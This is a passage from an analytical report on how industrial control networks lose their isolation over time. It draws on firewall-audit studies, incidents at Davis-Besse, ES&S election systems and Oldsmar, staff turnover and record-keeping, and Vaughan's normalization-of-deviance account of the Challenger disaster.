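If staff close only 90% of temporary connections and nobody looks for the rest, an average of one is left over each year, so about 20 remain after 20 years. If a yearly review finds and removes half of the leftovers, the number settles at about 2 just before each review and 1 just after.

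| Assumed share closed properly | Assumed yearly review | Average number left after 20 years | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 2 | 13% |
| 90% | None | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 90% | Finds a random half of the leftovers | 1 just after a review, 2 just before | 36% just after, 13% just before |
| 90% | Can find only half of all leftovers, however often it looks | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

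All of these inputs are assumptions, and a plant with real counts should use those instead. The last row matters most in practice. A review of the firewall's list will always find forgotten rules but will never find a forgotten modem, however often the plant repeats it. A plant that knows only that its reviews find about half of the leftover connections can't tell whether it will end up with one or ten.

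Even with the random review, a forgotten connection that a manager may have approved for a day stays open for about 18 months on average. It waits an average of six months for its first review and then has an even chance of surviving each one.

The calculation also assumes that staff forget connections independently. Real lapses probably cluster, because staff make several hurried changes in one night during a bad outage. As an extreme case, suppose that staff forget all 10 connections in 1% of years and none in the other years. The average number left after 20 years is still 2, but the chance that a plant has none left rises to 0.99^20, about 82%. The remaining plants would each have at least 10.

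### What audits of firewall rules show

*A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) examined 37 rule sets that organisations had supplied from their Check Point firewalls in 2000 and 2001. Wool didn't know what each organisation wanted its firewall to allow, so the study counted only breaches of widely accepted practice, 12 kinds in all. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half of the firewalls, and almost 80% of the firewalls had inbound rules that admitted any type of traffic.

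*Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) repeated the exercise on 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco firewalls. This time it covered 36 kinds of error, each defined in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009). More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that let some group of machines send any type of traffic to any destination, which resembles the rule that Dragos found. Microsoft file-sharing traffic, a common route for worms at the time, could enter from outside through 42% of them.

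Both studies are snapshots. Wool didn't follow any rule from its creation, so the figures can't show how many of the errors began as temporary changes. They do show that errors go with complexity. For a Check Point firewall, Wool defined complexity as

FC = (rules × interfaces) + objects,

where an interface is a connection to one network and an object is a named machine or group of machines. For a Cisco firewall, FC is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50. The number of errors then follows roughly

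errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10,

which gives 14 errors at a complexity of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000.

Wool concludes that large rule sets are too complex for administrators to manage effectively. That may be right, but larger rule sets could also show more errors simply because they contain more rules. Wool counts each kind of error once, no matter how many rules have it, and a longer list is more likely to include each kind at least once, even if administrators take the same care over every rule. Under either explanation, leftover rules make a firewall worse.

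The formula is a poor gauge of how open a firewall is, though. A Check Point firewall with the median number of rules (79), objects (572) and interfaces (4) has a complexity of 888 and a predicted 13.6 errors. Twenty leftover rules raise the complexity to 968 and the prediction to only 13.9, even if one of them permits all traffic and the firewall now blocks almost nothing.

Check Point introduced safer default settings in version 4.1 of its software, enough to avoid up to five of the 12 errors in the 2004 study. The average number of errors fell only from 9.63 to 7.17, most likely because administrators who upgraded existing firewalls carried over the old settings. So replacing the equipment doesn't necessarily clear out old decisions. Wool had also expected the more expensive Sun-based firewalls to have better rules than cheaper ones, but if anything their rules were worse. Wool suggests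 that these firewalls tended to have longer histories, several administrators and more complexity. That is a guess from a small sample, but it is consistent with old rules and settings building up over time.

Wool acknowledges that the samples are biased. The organisations were willing to pay for an audit, some perhaps because they had lost control of their firewall rules. Wool also co-founded a company that sells the auditing software. In defence of the findings, Wool points out that worms such as Blaster spread widely although a well-configured firewall would have blocked them. The firewalls were corporate, some of them at energy companies, and the data are more than 20 years old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to control networks today.

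Wool recommends giving a new network its own small firewall instead of adding more rules to the main one. The same approach suits supplier access, because a rule marked "temp" is easy to notice on a firewall with only six others.

### The consultant's line at Davis-Besse

Unlike a firewall rule, a line that goes around the firewall may not appear in any list that someone can read. The Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in January 2003 along such a line, although the corporate firewall blocked the port that Slammer used.

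In a notice to reactor operators, the NRC (2003) explained that a consultant supplied software that ran on one of the company's servers. The consultant's firm had a T1 line, a leased digital telephone circuit, which joined the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm disabled the safety display and also the plant's process computer, which was down for more than six hours.

Knowledge of the line was scattered. The consultant knew about it from using it. Poulsen (2003), in *US warns nuke plants of worm threat*, describes the plant's computer engineers as responsible for the line and attributes this to the NRC, but the NRC's notice makes a slightly weaker claim. Plant staff believed that a firewall protected their network, according to HITBSecNews' *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003).

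In February 2002, eleven months before the worm arrived, the NRC issued a security order that warned operators about outside connections bypassing their defences. The company's IT staff dealt with the order but didn't tell the plant computer engineers what they were doing. If Poulsen is right about who was responsible, the warning never reached the people who had such a connection.

Edward Markey, a member of Congress, took a harsher view in a letter to the NRC's chairman. Markey (2003) wrote that the line had reportedly stayed because nobody told the engineers, and he accused the IT staff of falsely claiming to have dealt with it. The NRC's notice supports his account of poor communication but doesn't establish that the staff made a false claim. Staff who checked every connection they knew about could have honestly reported that they had finished.

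The NRC doesn't say when the line was installed, and nothing in its notice suggests that anyone meant it to be temporary. Davis-Besse is therefore weak evidence that temporary links stay in place after they are needed, but better evidence that links are hard to close. A regulator's order is about the strongest pressure there is to close one, and this order stalled between two departments of the same company.

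Afterwards the company required its network staff to document all external connections, and it installed a firewall between the plant and corporate networks. The NRC's list of fixes does not include removing the consultant's line. According to Markey's letter, the NRC held that the company had not violated the agency's requirements.

### Election systems that stayed online

Some US counties use equipment from the manufacturer ES&S to send unofficial results over a network on election night. Officials were supposed to connect these systems only around Election Day and then disconnect them (Engadget, 2019). *Swing State Voting Systems Were Left Connected to the Internet for Months* (Morris, 2019) reports that researchers found about 35 systems that had stayed connected, some for months or years. Some local authorities didn't know theirs were online.

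This is a clearer example than Davis-Besse, because the procedure set a time limit and the systems stayed online past it. The researchers had been looking since July 2018, according to WisPolitics, a Wisconsin political news service, so repeated scans could show that a system stayed online between elections.

The county is under much more pressure to open the link by election night, a fixed date when candidates and reporters are waiting for the numbers, than to close it a few days later. It will also need the link at the next election, and would be publicly embarrassed if the link failed to come back up that night. Leaving it connected is easy and requires no deliberate decision.

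ES&S disputed the finding's significance. The researchers could see only the firewalls from the internet. Motherboard, the technology site that broke the story, reported that more sensitive machines sat behind them, including the system that some counties use to program voting machines. Gary Weber, a vice president at ES&S, replied that nothing connected to the firewall was exposed to the internet. Both accounts can be true, since a firewall can be reachable while it blocks access to everything behind it. Even if the firewall did block access, the security of those machines depended on its settings for months, although the procedure allowed the connection for only a few days in election week.

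ES&S's assurances also deserve some caution. According to Engadget, the company admitted to Senator Ron Wyden in 2018 that some of its election systems had contained vulnerable remote-access tools, after repeatedly denying it. WisPolitics found that the Wisconsin election commission had claimed in a post on its website for nearly three years that voting equipment was not connected to the internet.

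### Unused software at Oldsmar

Software on a single computer can also keep a connection available after it is no longer needed. TeamViewer, for example, lets a remote person see the screen and control the mouse. It normally connects outward to its maker's servers, so it may work without a new firewall rule, and it stays available until someone removes it. Staff can stop using it without taking any action, so they can easily mistake that for closing the connection.

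On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, watched the cursor on a control screen move by itself and raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that controls acidity, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator changed it back immediately, and the water supply was unaffected. CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* attributed the change to unidentified intruders. According to the local sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, the plant had stopped using TeamViewer, a remote-access program, six months earlier but had left it installed. This detail comes from the Wall Street Journal as cited by techyes, an anonymous website, but Digital Guardian, a security company, cites a matching Reuters report.

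Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) complicates this. According to the report, the operator was not alarmed when the cursor first moved that morning because supervisors regularly monitored the plant remotely, often from home. If they used TeamViewer for this, it was still in use rather than left over. If they used another program, the plant had two remote access programs and needed only one. The laboratory worked from public reports, so it can't settle which program they used.

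Doubts about the intruder began within days. Christopher Krebs, a former director of CISA, testified that an insider was "very likely" responsible. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the event, described it as an employee's mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. If someone changed the setting from the plant's own keyboard, the remote software played no part. The sheriff's statement would still be evidence that the software stayed in place after the plant stopped using it, but the incident would not show that anyone exploited it.

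The pandemic made temporary connections more likely to become permanent. Forrester's *(Likely) First Cyberintrusion Into An American Water Treatment System* notes that the pandemic made it even harder to give staff and suppliers remote access to critical systems. Plants that opened remote access in the spring of 2020 had good reason to, and had to do it quickly. The need then faded over many months, at different speeds for different staff, so there was no particular day when an administrator would have thought to close the connection.

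## Staff turnover and records that no longer match the network

A plant can lose track of its isolation even if nobody changes the cabling. The people who knew why each link existed leave, and the drawings go out of date. New staff then decide what to connect, remove or inspect based on an inaccurate picture of the network.

### Four versions of one network

The designed network is the set of connections the owner approved, before commissioning or through a later formal change. The recorded network is what the current drawings, equipment lists and firewall documents show. The installed network consists of the actual cables, radios and settings, and the remembered network is what the staff believe they have. All four may match on commissioning day, but any two can differ after that.

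| Pair | How they come apart | Example at a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Designed and installed | An installer departs from the plan, or someone adds a link without approval | A supplier leaves a test modem in a cabinet |
| Designed and recorded | Someone redraws the diagram from what is on site | The new drawing includes the modem, which now looks approved |
| Designed and remembered | Staff forget a restriction or the reason for it | Operators think the designers simply never got round to linking the chemical dosing controller |
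| Recorded and installed | Someone changes the equipment but not the drawing | A technician moves a cable to a spare port during a night repair |
| Recorded and remembered | Staff who know of an error in the drawing never correct it | Two electricians know that the drawing shows a cable they removed years ago |
| Installed and remembered | Staff leave, or use the word "isolated" loosely | Operators call the pumps isolated although a laptop collects their logs |

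Only the installed network determines which paths exist, and the design is the standard for judging them. Records and staff memories of the network matter because people rely on them when deciding what to change.

Staff can believe a network is isolated even when they know how data leaves it. In the Tofino Security blog post *SCADA Security*, Eric Byres recounts a conversation with a control engineer who called a plant's turbomachinery completely isolated. Asked how operating logs got to the maintenance system, the engineer described a laptop that staff plugged into the control network every week and then into the corporate one. The plant also had modems for remote monitoring. The engineer knew about all these paths but did not count them as connections. Staff had never patched the control computers or installed antivirus software because they thought an isolated system didn't need either.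 This is one conversation, retold by a company that sells industrial firewalls, but it shows why asking how the logs get out is a better way to survey a plant than asking whether it is isolated.

### How fast the commissioning team disappears

If 10% of a commissioning team's remaining members leave each year, the share still there after t years is 0.9^t. Half the team has left in less than seven years. Of 20 people, about four (21%) remain after 15 years and on average fewer than one (4%) after 30.

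A fact about the network is likely to last longer at the plant if more people know it. If only one engineer knew why a link existed, there is a 21% chance that engineer is still there in year 15. If three knew, the chance that at least one remains is about 50% in year 15 and 12% in year 30.

Departing staff can tell their successors what they know. Suppose one post holds the knowledge and each departing holder passes it on half the time. The yearly chance of losing it falls from 10% to 5%, and the chance that it survives 30 years is 0.95^30, or about 21%. That is about the same as its chance of surviving 15 years without handovers. For a 90% chance of keeping the knowledge for 30 years, about 96 or 97 of every 100 handovers would have to succeed.

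A constant 10% turnover rate is a simplification. Newcomers often leave sooner than established staff, so some of the original team may stay longer than the formula predicts. Retirement has the opposite effect, since an engineer who was 40 at commissioning would be 70 in year 30. Contractors' staff, who may do much of the commissioning, can leave within months.

Low turnover can also leave records out of date. People often draw network diagrams and then rarely update them until they need them, according to *How to Document Computer Networks* (2020).

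Staff who remember the network rarely need the drawings, so errors in them go unnoticed. If ten operators join a waterworks at about 30 and stay until they retire, nobody has to learn the plant from drawings for three decades, and then all ten leave within a few years. By then, the plant can have worse drawings than one that has to train a replacement every year.

### Forgotten reasons

Suppose a firewall rule lets one address in another city reach a controller. The engineer who wrote the rule knew that the address belonged to a laboratory that calibrates the chlorine sensors each spring. If the engineer leaves without explaining this in a short comment beside the rule, colleagues see only the address. The rule then stays, like the leftover temporary rules, because nobody can say what would stop working without it.

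Prohibitions are easier to lose, because a drawing shows the links that exist but not the ones designers ruled out. A missing line between two boxes may mean that a wrong command sent over that link could release chlorine, or that nobody needed the link in 1998. Suppose that in year 18 an engineer proposes a cable to the dosing controller so that operators can see everything on one screen. The proposal has a sponsor and a budget, the person who would have objected retired years ago, and nobody at the meeting knows why the cable doesn't already exist. Staff tend to keep links whose purpose they have forgotten and to add links that were left out for forgotten reasons, so the plant ends up with more connections.

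A new engineer who learns the plant's network from drawings that no longer match it may wrongly believe the plant is isolated. For example, before a risky software update, the engineer might unplug the only outside link shown on the diagram, unaware that a supplier's modem in a cabinet still accepts incoming calls.

Sometimes the owner's staff never knew the reasons for the network's security decisions. *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (Katulić, Sumina et al., 2026) reports on three focus groups with 11 people from four Croatian system integrators, the firms that build and often maintain control systems for their owners. Participants described owners who gave so little direction on security that the integrator made the decisions by default. The reasons for those decisions then stay with the integrator's employees, and the owner loses access to those employees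 when the contract goes to another firm.

A merger can give more computers access to a plant's network without any change at the plant. Companies commonly number their internal computers from the same blocks of private addresses, such as those beginning with 10. Suppose the plant's firewall admits any address beginning with 10, a rule its author wrote to admit the company's own offices. When the merged company joins the two business networks, the rule may also admit the other firm's 3,000 computers. The firewall still matches its documentation, but only the author knew that the rule was meant for the original offices.

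### Who owns the boundary

The firewall between the office and plant networks sits between the IT and OT departments. IT staff may not know which messages a pump needs, and OT staff may never have logged in to the firewall, so each can reasonably assume that the other reviews the rules. For *Exploring the Security Culture of Operational Technology (OT) Organisations* (2023), Evripidou, Ani and colleagues interviewed 33 people from 25 organisations. According to the summary of the results by Flå, Thieme and colleagues in *Cybersecurity Challenges in Industrial Control Systems*, operations traditionally belonged to the engineering department and security to IT, and this divide hindered governance and communication. Organisations also gave existing staff security duties without training them.

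Flå and colleagues found a similar divide in interviews with representatives of ten Norwegian companies in oil and gas, food and drink, and electricity. One participant said that plants bought equipment themselves and were "not used to involving IT at all". A device with a built-in radio could therefore arrive without IT knowing. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, IT staff handled a regulator's order without telling the plant's computer engineers.

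*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a survey of 330 professionals for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asked what had prevented full control of remote access. Some respondents chose unclear ownership between IT and OT, but more chose a lack of time, money or staff (60%) and the limitations of old systems (46%). Ownership may therefore be a smaller problem than the interviews suggest. However, the survey would miss some ownership problems, because a department that is sure the other one owns the boundary doesn't consider ownership unclear.

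The same uncertainty exists between owners and contractors. Most of the integrators in the Croatian study held the owner responsible after handover and said that contracts typically don't define security duties. Katulić and colleagues conclude that neither side clearly knows whom to notify about an intrusion. They heard only from integrators, and Flå and colleagues heard only from owners, so each study gives one side's account.

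NCSC wants every business case to include an accountable senior person, which would settle who owns new connections. But a plant built in 1995 may have dozens of links that predate any such rule, and someone has to find those links before assigning them owners.

### How many owners have an inventory

In Christopher's survey, 31% of respondents had no formal central inventory of their active remote access points, or no inventory at all. Remote access points are among the first things an owner would need to list to check isolation. The respondents were mostly people interested in industrial security, so the share among all plants may well be higher.

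Other figures measure slightly different things. IT Brew's *NCSC and CISA offer guidance* (2025) cites a Ponemon Institute survey in which 42% of 620 IT and security practitioners, who were not plant staff, said their organisation had an asset inventory programme. *OT Security in 2026*, a trade article by Kraus (2026), puts the share of organisations with a fully automated OT inventory at 57% in Germany, 54% in the United States and 33% elsewhere, though an automated inventory isn't necessarily complete.

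The Norwegian interviews show why the lists are hard to keep. Most participants raised the subject without being asked. Several used automated tools for servers and routers, but controllers and remote units were harder, and one participant said that these relied more on manual input. The records are therefore likely to be weakest for the devices that operate valves and pumps. Another participant thought the company's inventory might be up to date but found it hard to keep it that way.

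An owner can also keep relying on isolation after the network has changed. *Helping IT and OT Defenders Collaborate* (2019) describes a fictitious company, based on several real ones, that relied on the isolation of its facilities network as a security control. But several of its newest buildings already sent sensor readings to the corporate network, and newer devices might have had uncontrolled cellular links to the internet.

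### The 2025 guidance on architecture records

Governments have begun to treat outdated network records as a problem in their own right. NCSC's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, which CISA (2025) announced on 29 September 2025, has backing from agencies in seven countries. It recommends that owners keep a "definitive record", an accurate view of the system that they update with every change.

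For each connection, NCSC wants the owner to record:

- what the device communicates with, and which other devices depend on it
- an approved business case, and a process for reviewing whether the link is still necessary
- the protocols and port numbers in use, and how the owner secures them
- the existing protections, and any limits, such as low bandwidth, on adding more
- what an intruder could reach by taking over the connection

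For outside connections, the owner should also record who is at the far end, how far to trust them, what access their contract requires and whether they have installed a separate way in, such as a 4G modem inside a device. Recording the business case for each link preserves the reason it was allowed. The list covers only links that exist, so an owner who wants later staff to know that a connection was refused has to record the refusal too.

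NCSC tells owners to gather information from staff, old designs, device settings and passive monitoring, which listens to traffic without sending any. It doesn't tell them to trust one source above the rest. They should check each item for completeness, accuracy, consistency and age, and investigate any conflicts until they have a consistent picture of the plant's current state. If monitoring disagrees with the drawings, they must find out whether someone planned the change and, if so, document it.

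Redrawing the diagram to match the network doesn't restore the isolation, and it can erase the evidence that the isolation decayed. NCSC's requirement for version control guards against that loss, provided that somebody reads the old versions. An unplanned link needs to be removed or newly approved before anyone corrects the diagram.

Some of NCSC's advice is optimistic for an old plant. It suggests that where nobody has managed changes formally, the organisation's experts probably still know about them. With 10% turnover, that becomes doubtful after a decade or so. NCSC also advises owners to start with the most exposed systems, judged partly by the number of outside connections, but that number is one of the things owners are trying to find out. Riotta reports in *OT operators urged to map networks or risk major blind spots* that analysts caution that mapping decades-old networks may be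 harder in practice. Active scanning, which queries every device, would find more equipment, but NCSC warns that it can freeze or crash old controllers.

A complete record would be useful to an attacker, so NCSC wants only people who need it to have access. But an owner who restricts access too tightly may lose knowledge of the network when staff leave. This is much less likely if three people share that knowledge than if only one person has it.

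### Whether good records are enough

If staff write down the reasons for network changes, their successors can still learn them after turnover. Records cannot be relied on to show every connection, however, because they contain only what somebody chose to report. One participant in the Croatian study described an owner who wanted to attribute the cost of replacing ransomware-infected equipment to the installation of 100 metres of cable. Anyone who later consulted those accounts would not learn about the infection. People who install an unapproved modem have a similar reason to leave it out of the records.

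Records therefore need checking against the plant. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), an earlier guide to inventories, recommends that owners combine documents with a physical inspection and a network survey, and assign people to collect and validate the data. Its 14 priority fields for each device include protocols, ports and location, but none records what the device connects to, so even a complete device list doesn't show every path.

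Comparing sources also gives a rough estimate of how many connections they all missed, using the same method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the records list 40 connections, and a month of monitoring finds 30, of which 24 are on the list. Together they show 46. Monitoring found 24 of the 40 recorded connections, or 60%. If it found the same share of all connections, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total, and four appear in neither source.

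The estimate assumes that monitoring detects unrecorded links as easily as recorded ones, which is unlikely. A cellular modem inside a supplier's pump controller may be missing from the drawing and also send its data by radio, bypassing every monitored switch. The true number of hidden links is therefore probably above four. Each method finds paths that the others miss. An inspector who opens the cabinet might see the modem's aerial but would not see a bad firewall rule.

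Few plants can make the comparison. Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. *Launched*, Dragos' announcement of its yearly review, reports that 46% of the company's own assessments found adequate monitoring. Customers who pay for an assessment are probably better equipped than most, and Dragos has a commercial interest in both figures because it sells monitoring. Only 10% of Christopher's respondents had full visibility at level 2 of the Purdue model, which includes control-room machines. Monitoring can make a large difference where owners install it. One Norwegian participant said that before the company had a monitoring tool, its view of equipment and traffic "was like a blur".

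A connection can remain in place even when the records are accurate and verified. At Hatch, technicians already knew about the two-way link between the office and control networks when the software update shut the reactor down. Turnover and bad drawings explain why many links go unnoticed, but not why people leave a known link in place.

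## Normalization of deviance

Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the process by which a group comes to treat a known departure from a standard as acceptable, so that people can go on working with it for years. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Security specialists have since applied it to office and control networks, often to describe people who get used to breaking rules, although the engineers Vaughan studied had largely followed theirs.

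### What the O-rings were supposed to do

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel cases, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint between them. The design used putty to shield the rings from the burning fuel and relied on pressure at ignition to push the primary ring into the gap and close it, with the secondary ring as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the accident, neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings, so they expected no damage.

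Tests and flights contradicted that expectation, and each time the people responsible found a way to classify the result and carry on.

| When | What engineers found | How NASA or Thiokol treated it |
|---|---|---|
| 1977, pressure test | The joint opened under pressure instead of closing | Thiokol did not expect significant problems |
| November 1980, before the first flight | The backup ring might not seal once the motor passed 40% of its maximum pressure | NASA listed the joint as critical but as having a backup |
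| November 1981, second flight | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inch into a primary ring | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty and tested ways of applying it |
| 1982, further tests | The backup ring did not work once the joint had opened | NASA relisted the joint as having no backup, and flights continued |
| July 1985 | A backup ring in a nozzle joint showed erosion, so the primary had failed | NASA imposed a "launch constraint", which the booster manager then waived for each flight |
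| January 1986, the night before launch | The forecast was colder than for any earlier launch | Managers accepted the risk |

*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes a five-step sequence behind these decisions. Engineers found a sign of danger, NASA formally acknowledged the increased risk, engineers analysed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The first round produced a numerical limit on erosion. When the next flight returned safely, the limit became a precedent, and engineers judged later damage against it. They stopped asking why gas was reaching the ring and instead asked whether the erosion was within the range they had already accepted.

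The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, and that Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. After years of decisions to fly with damaged O-rings, the engineers had to show that this flight was different.

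### The three parts of the theory

One of the three parts of Vaughan's account is the production of culture, which took place inside the work group of engineers and managers who looked after the boosters. Decision by decision, they built up a shared belief that the joint was safe to fly. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warning signs did not shake that belief. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by others with little or none and a repair seemed to have worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. Once damage became frequent, it was routine, and engineers took the repetition to mean that the joint was behaving as predicted. The shuttle was also experimental and came back from every mission with faults in many parts, so another booster fault did not stand out.

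The wider culture of production explains why the group kept deciding the same way. The White House and Congress had cut the shuttle's budget from the start, and NASA needed a busy launch schedule to keep its funding. Engineers expected, from training and experience, to trade cost and schedule against safety. A booster manager told Vaughan about spending far more time on parachute problems than on the joints, because boosters without working parachutes sank and were expensive to replace. The manager said eroding O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences."

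Structural secrecy explains why nobody outside the group stopped it. People throughout NASA knew about the erosion, so concealment was not the problem. But the four-level review before each launch began with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments and had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the top level, with the ambiguities gone. External safety inspectors visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if the engineers already considered it serious. An auditor who reviews a plant's firewall from a summary written by the network team is in much the same position.

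In Vaughan's view, no single factor was enough. Without budget pressure, NASA might have stopped to redesign the joint, and better-informed reviewers might have made it stop.

### Engineers who followed the rules

Vaughan began with the opposite theory because she was looking for a case of organisational misconduct. The Commission's report seemed to describe one, with schedule pressure, broken rules and managers who kept a dispute from their superiors. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked the three most controversial apparent violations against NASA's procedures and found that all three complied.

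The waivers are the clearest example. The Presidential Commission reported that the booster manager regularly waived the launch constraint in 1985, and its members took this to mean that he had ignored it. Vaughan found that a launch constraint at NASA required an extra review but did not forbid flight. A waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after that review. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was astonished to find "acceptable risk" on the booster charts and compared the flights to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. A NASA procedure written before the first flight required engineers to decide whether the risk that remained after every precaution was acceptable, and they used the words to record that they had done so.

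Careful paperwork does not protect against normalization. A plant could complete a change form for every new link and still lose its isolation if staff justified each link by comparing it with the one before.

Vaughan writes that nobody violated any rules, which is probably too strong. The Presidential Commission found that NASA did not report the 1981 erosion at the top-level review for the next flight or enter the damage in the system that tracked other flight anomalies. The Commission also cites a 1979 memorandum, drafted by the NASA engineer Leon Ray, that called Thiokol's view of the design "completely unacceptable". Vaughan answers that Ray later helped to improve the joint and that, before the final teleconference, he too considered the boosters an acceptable risk. Her evidence is very good on the formal decisions but less conclusive on what people failed to pass on.

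Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who objected most vigorously to the launch, had a different complaint. After reading Vaughan's draft, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, since he and several colleagues objected that night, which shows that their surroundings did not determine what each person would do. But Vaughan's claim is about what the organisation would do. She argued that replacing the managers would not help, because their successors would face the same pressures, and she predicted another accident.

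In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, after a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing. Foam had been coming loose for years, and NASA had grown used to it because the shuttles kept returning safely. The official investigators found the same three causes as Vaughan's book, but Vaughan worked on their staff, so their finding does not independently confirm hers. The investigators found one difference, an informal chain of command that operated outside NASA's rules.

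The safety reforms NASA made after Challenger had since weakened. The Commission had asked for a central safety office with direct authority over safety agency-wide. NASA created the office without giving it that authority, and the local safety offices were still funded by the activities they oversaw. Budget cuts later reduced the safety staff. A plant that removes stray network connections after an incident should expect its fix to weaken in a similar way, unless whoever checks for new connections has a separate budget.

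### Negligence, violation and accepted risk

A waterworks' dosing controller might have a supplier's modem that is not in the design. If the modem stays because nobody opened the cabinet, the failure is negligence. If a technician connects it to avoid driving to the site, knowing that the rules forbid it, that is deliberate violation. If a manager compares the modem with the written design, estimates what an intruder could do through it and signs off on the risk until a set date, that is informed acceptance, although the modem still counts as decay of the network's isolation.

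Normalization resembles informed acceptance because someone does look at the modem and judge it tolerable. But that judgement then replaces the original standard, and some years later the staff no longer think the modem needs to be assessed.

An auditor could tell these cases apart by asking about the modem. Negligent staff will not know it is there, and the technician who broke the rule will probably avoid the subject. The manager who accepted the risk can name the standard and say how far the modem departs from it. Staff who have normalized the modem will mention it freely, if they think of it, and will find the question puzzling. The control engineer who told Eric Byres that the turbomachinery was isolated, and then described the weekly trip with a laptop, answered this way.

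Many leftover links do not fit normalization of deviance. Perhaps nobody ever judged whether the firewall rule named "temp" that Dragos found was acceptable. At Hatch, the technicians still thought the two-way link needed correcting. The safety theorists Jens Rasmussen, Scott Snook and Sidney Dekker describe how practice can drift without anyone judging the deviation acceptable.

### The argument applied to networks

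Normalization of deviance explains lost isolation only if four conditions hold: a connection departs from the standard, nobody notices any harm, staff take the absence of harm as evidence that the connection is safe, and they then use it as the baseline for the next one. If all four hold and people keep asking for links, the network becomes steadily more connected while everyone thinks it is about as safe as it was the year before.

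Normalization of deviance requires a standard to deviate from. If the owner left decisions about connections to an integrator, or the drawings are gone, staff may have no standard to compare a new link with. Such a plant can still gain links quickly, but the term doesn't describe that growth.

Even a dangerous link often causes no noticed harm. For example, a link with a 20% chance of an intrusion each year has a 33% chance of going five years without one.

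Whether those quiet years are evidence of safety depends on how many intrusions the staff would notice. Assume that a link is either risky, with a 20% yearly chance of an intrusion, or fairly safe, with a 2% chance, and that the staff start out thinking the two equally likely. Let d be the share of intrusions they would notice. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the link is risky after n years in which they noticed nothing is

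(1 − 0.2d)ⁿ / [(1 − 0.2d)ⁿ + (1 − 0.02d)ⁿ].

| Share of intrusions noticed | Belief that the link is risky after 5 quiet years | After 20 quiet years | Chance that an intruder has already been in unnoticed by year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| Half | 38% | 13% | 20% |
| One in ten | 48% | 41% | 35% |
| None | 50% | 50% | 38% |

Staff who would notice every intrusion are right to relax somewhat. Their estimate of the yearly chance of an intrusion falls from 11% to about 7% over the five years. If they would notice only one intrusion in ten, it falls only to 10.6%, and they would need about 56 quiet years to reach the 27% that fully informed staff reach in five. Few control networks will last that long. Relaxing after quiet years is therefore sound in principle, and the mistake is relaxing too much. People who have never detected an intrusion have little evidence of whether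 they are in the top row of the table or near the bottom.

Nobody has measured d for control networks in general, but Dragos reports that its customers struggled to obtain the data needed to establish what had happened. One in ten is a guess, but it isn't obviously pessimistic, because an intruder who only copies drawings doesn't stop any pumps and may go unnoticed. Staff would notice nearly all sabotage that stopped pumps, but sabotage is much rarer than intrusion, so an owner who cares only about stopped pumps learns even less about the link from a few years without sabotage.

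NASA's engineers had better evidence than this, because they recovered the boosters and could measure the damage. Even so, the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of losing the shuttle, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 38% of the time.

In the last step, one tolerated link becomes many. Suppose a supplier's access to one controller has caused no trouble and someone requests access to a second. The reviewer can compare the request with the design, which allows no such access, or with the existing link, which has been in place for years. Comparing it with the existing link is quicker and makes the request look modest. If each approval makes the network 25% more exposed than the last accepted state, ten approvals make it about nine times as exposed as the design, even though no reviewer has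 approved a large increase.

Precedents of this kind survive changes of staff. Vaughan observes that newcomers may object at first, then go along once they learn the reasoning and hear that this is how the place works. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a hospital interview study, a participant recalls a clinician who at first found the hospital's loose handling of blood requests odd and said that people who had been there a while simply accepted it. This is one second-hand remark, but it illustrates how a plant can keep the modem even after hiring an engineer who recognizes the risk.

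### Applications and their evidence

The fullest application outside engineering is to hospitals. Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, lists seven factors that help staff get used to unsafe practice:

- The rules seem stupid or inefficient.
- Knowledge of the rules is imperfect and uneven.
- New work and new technology disrupt established habits.
- Staff break a rule for the good of the patient.
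- Staff believe that the rule is not meant for people like them.
- Workers are afraid to speak up.
- Leaders withhold or water down bad news.

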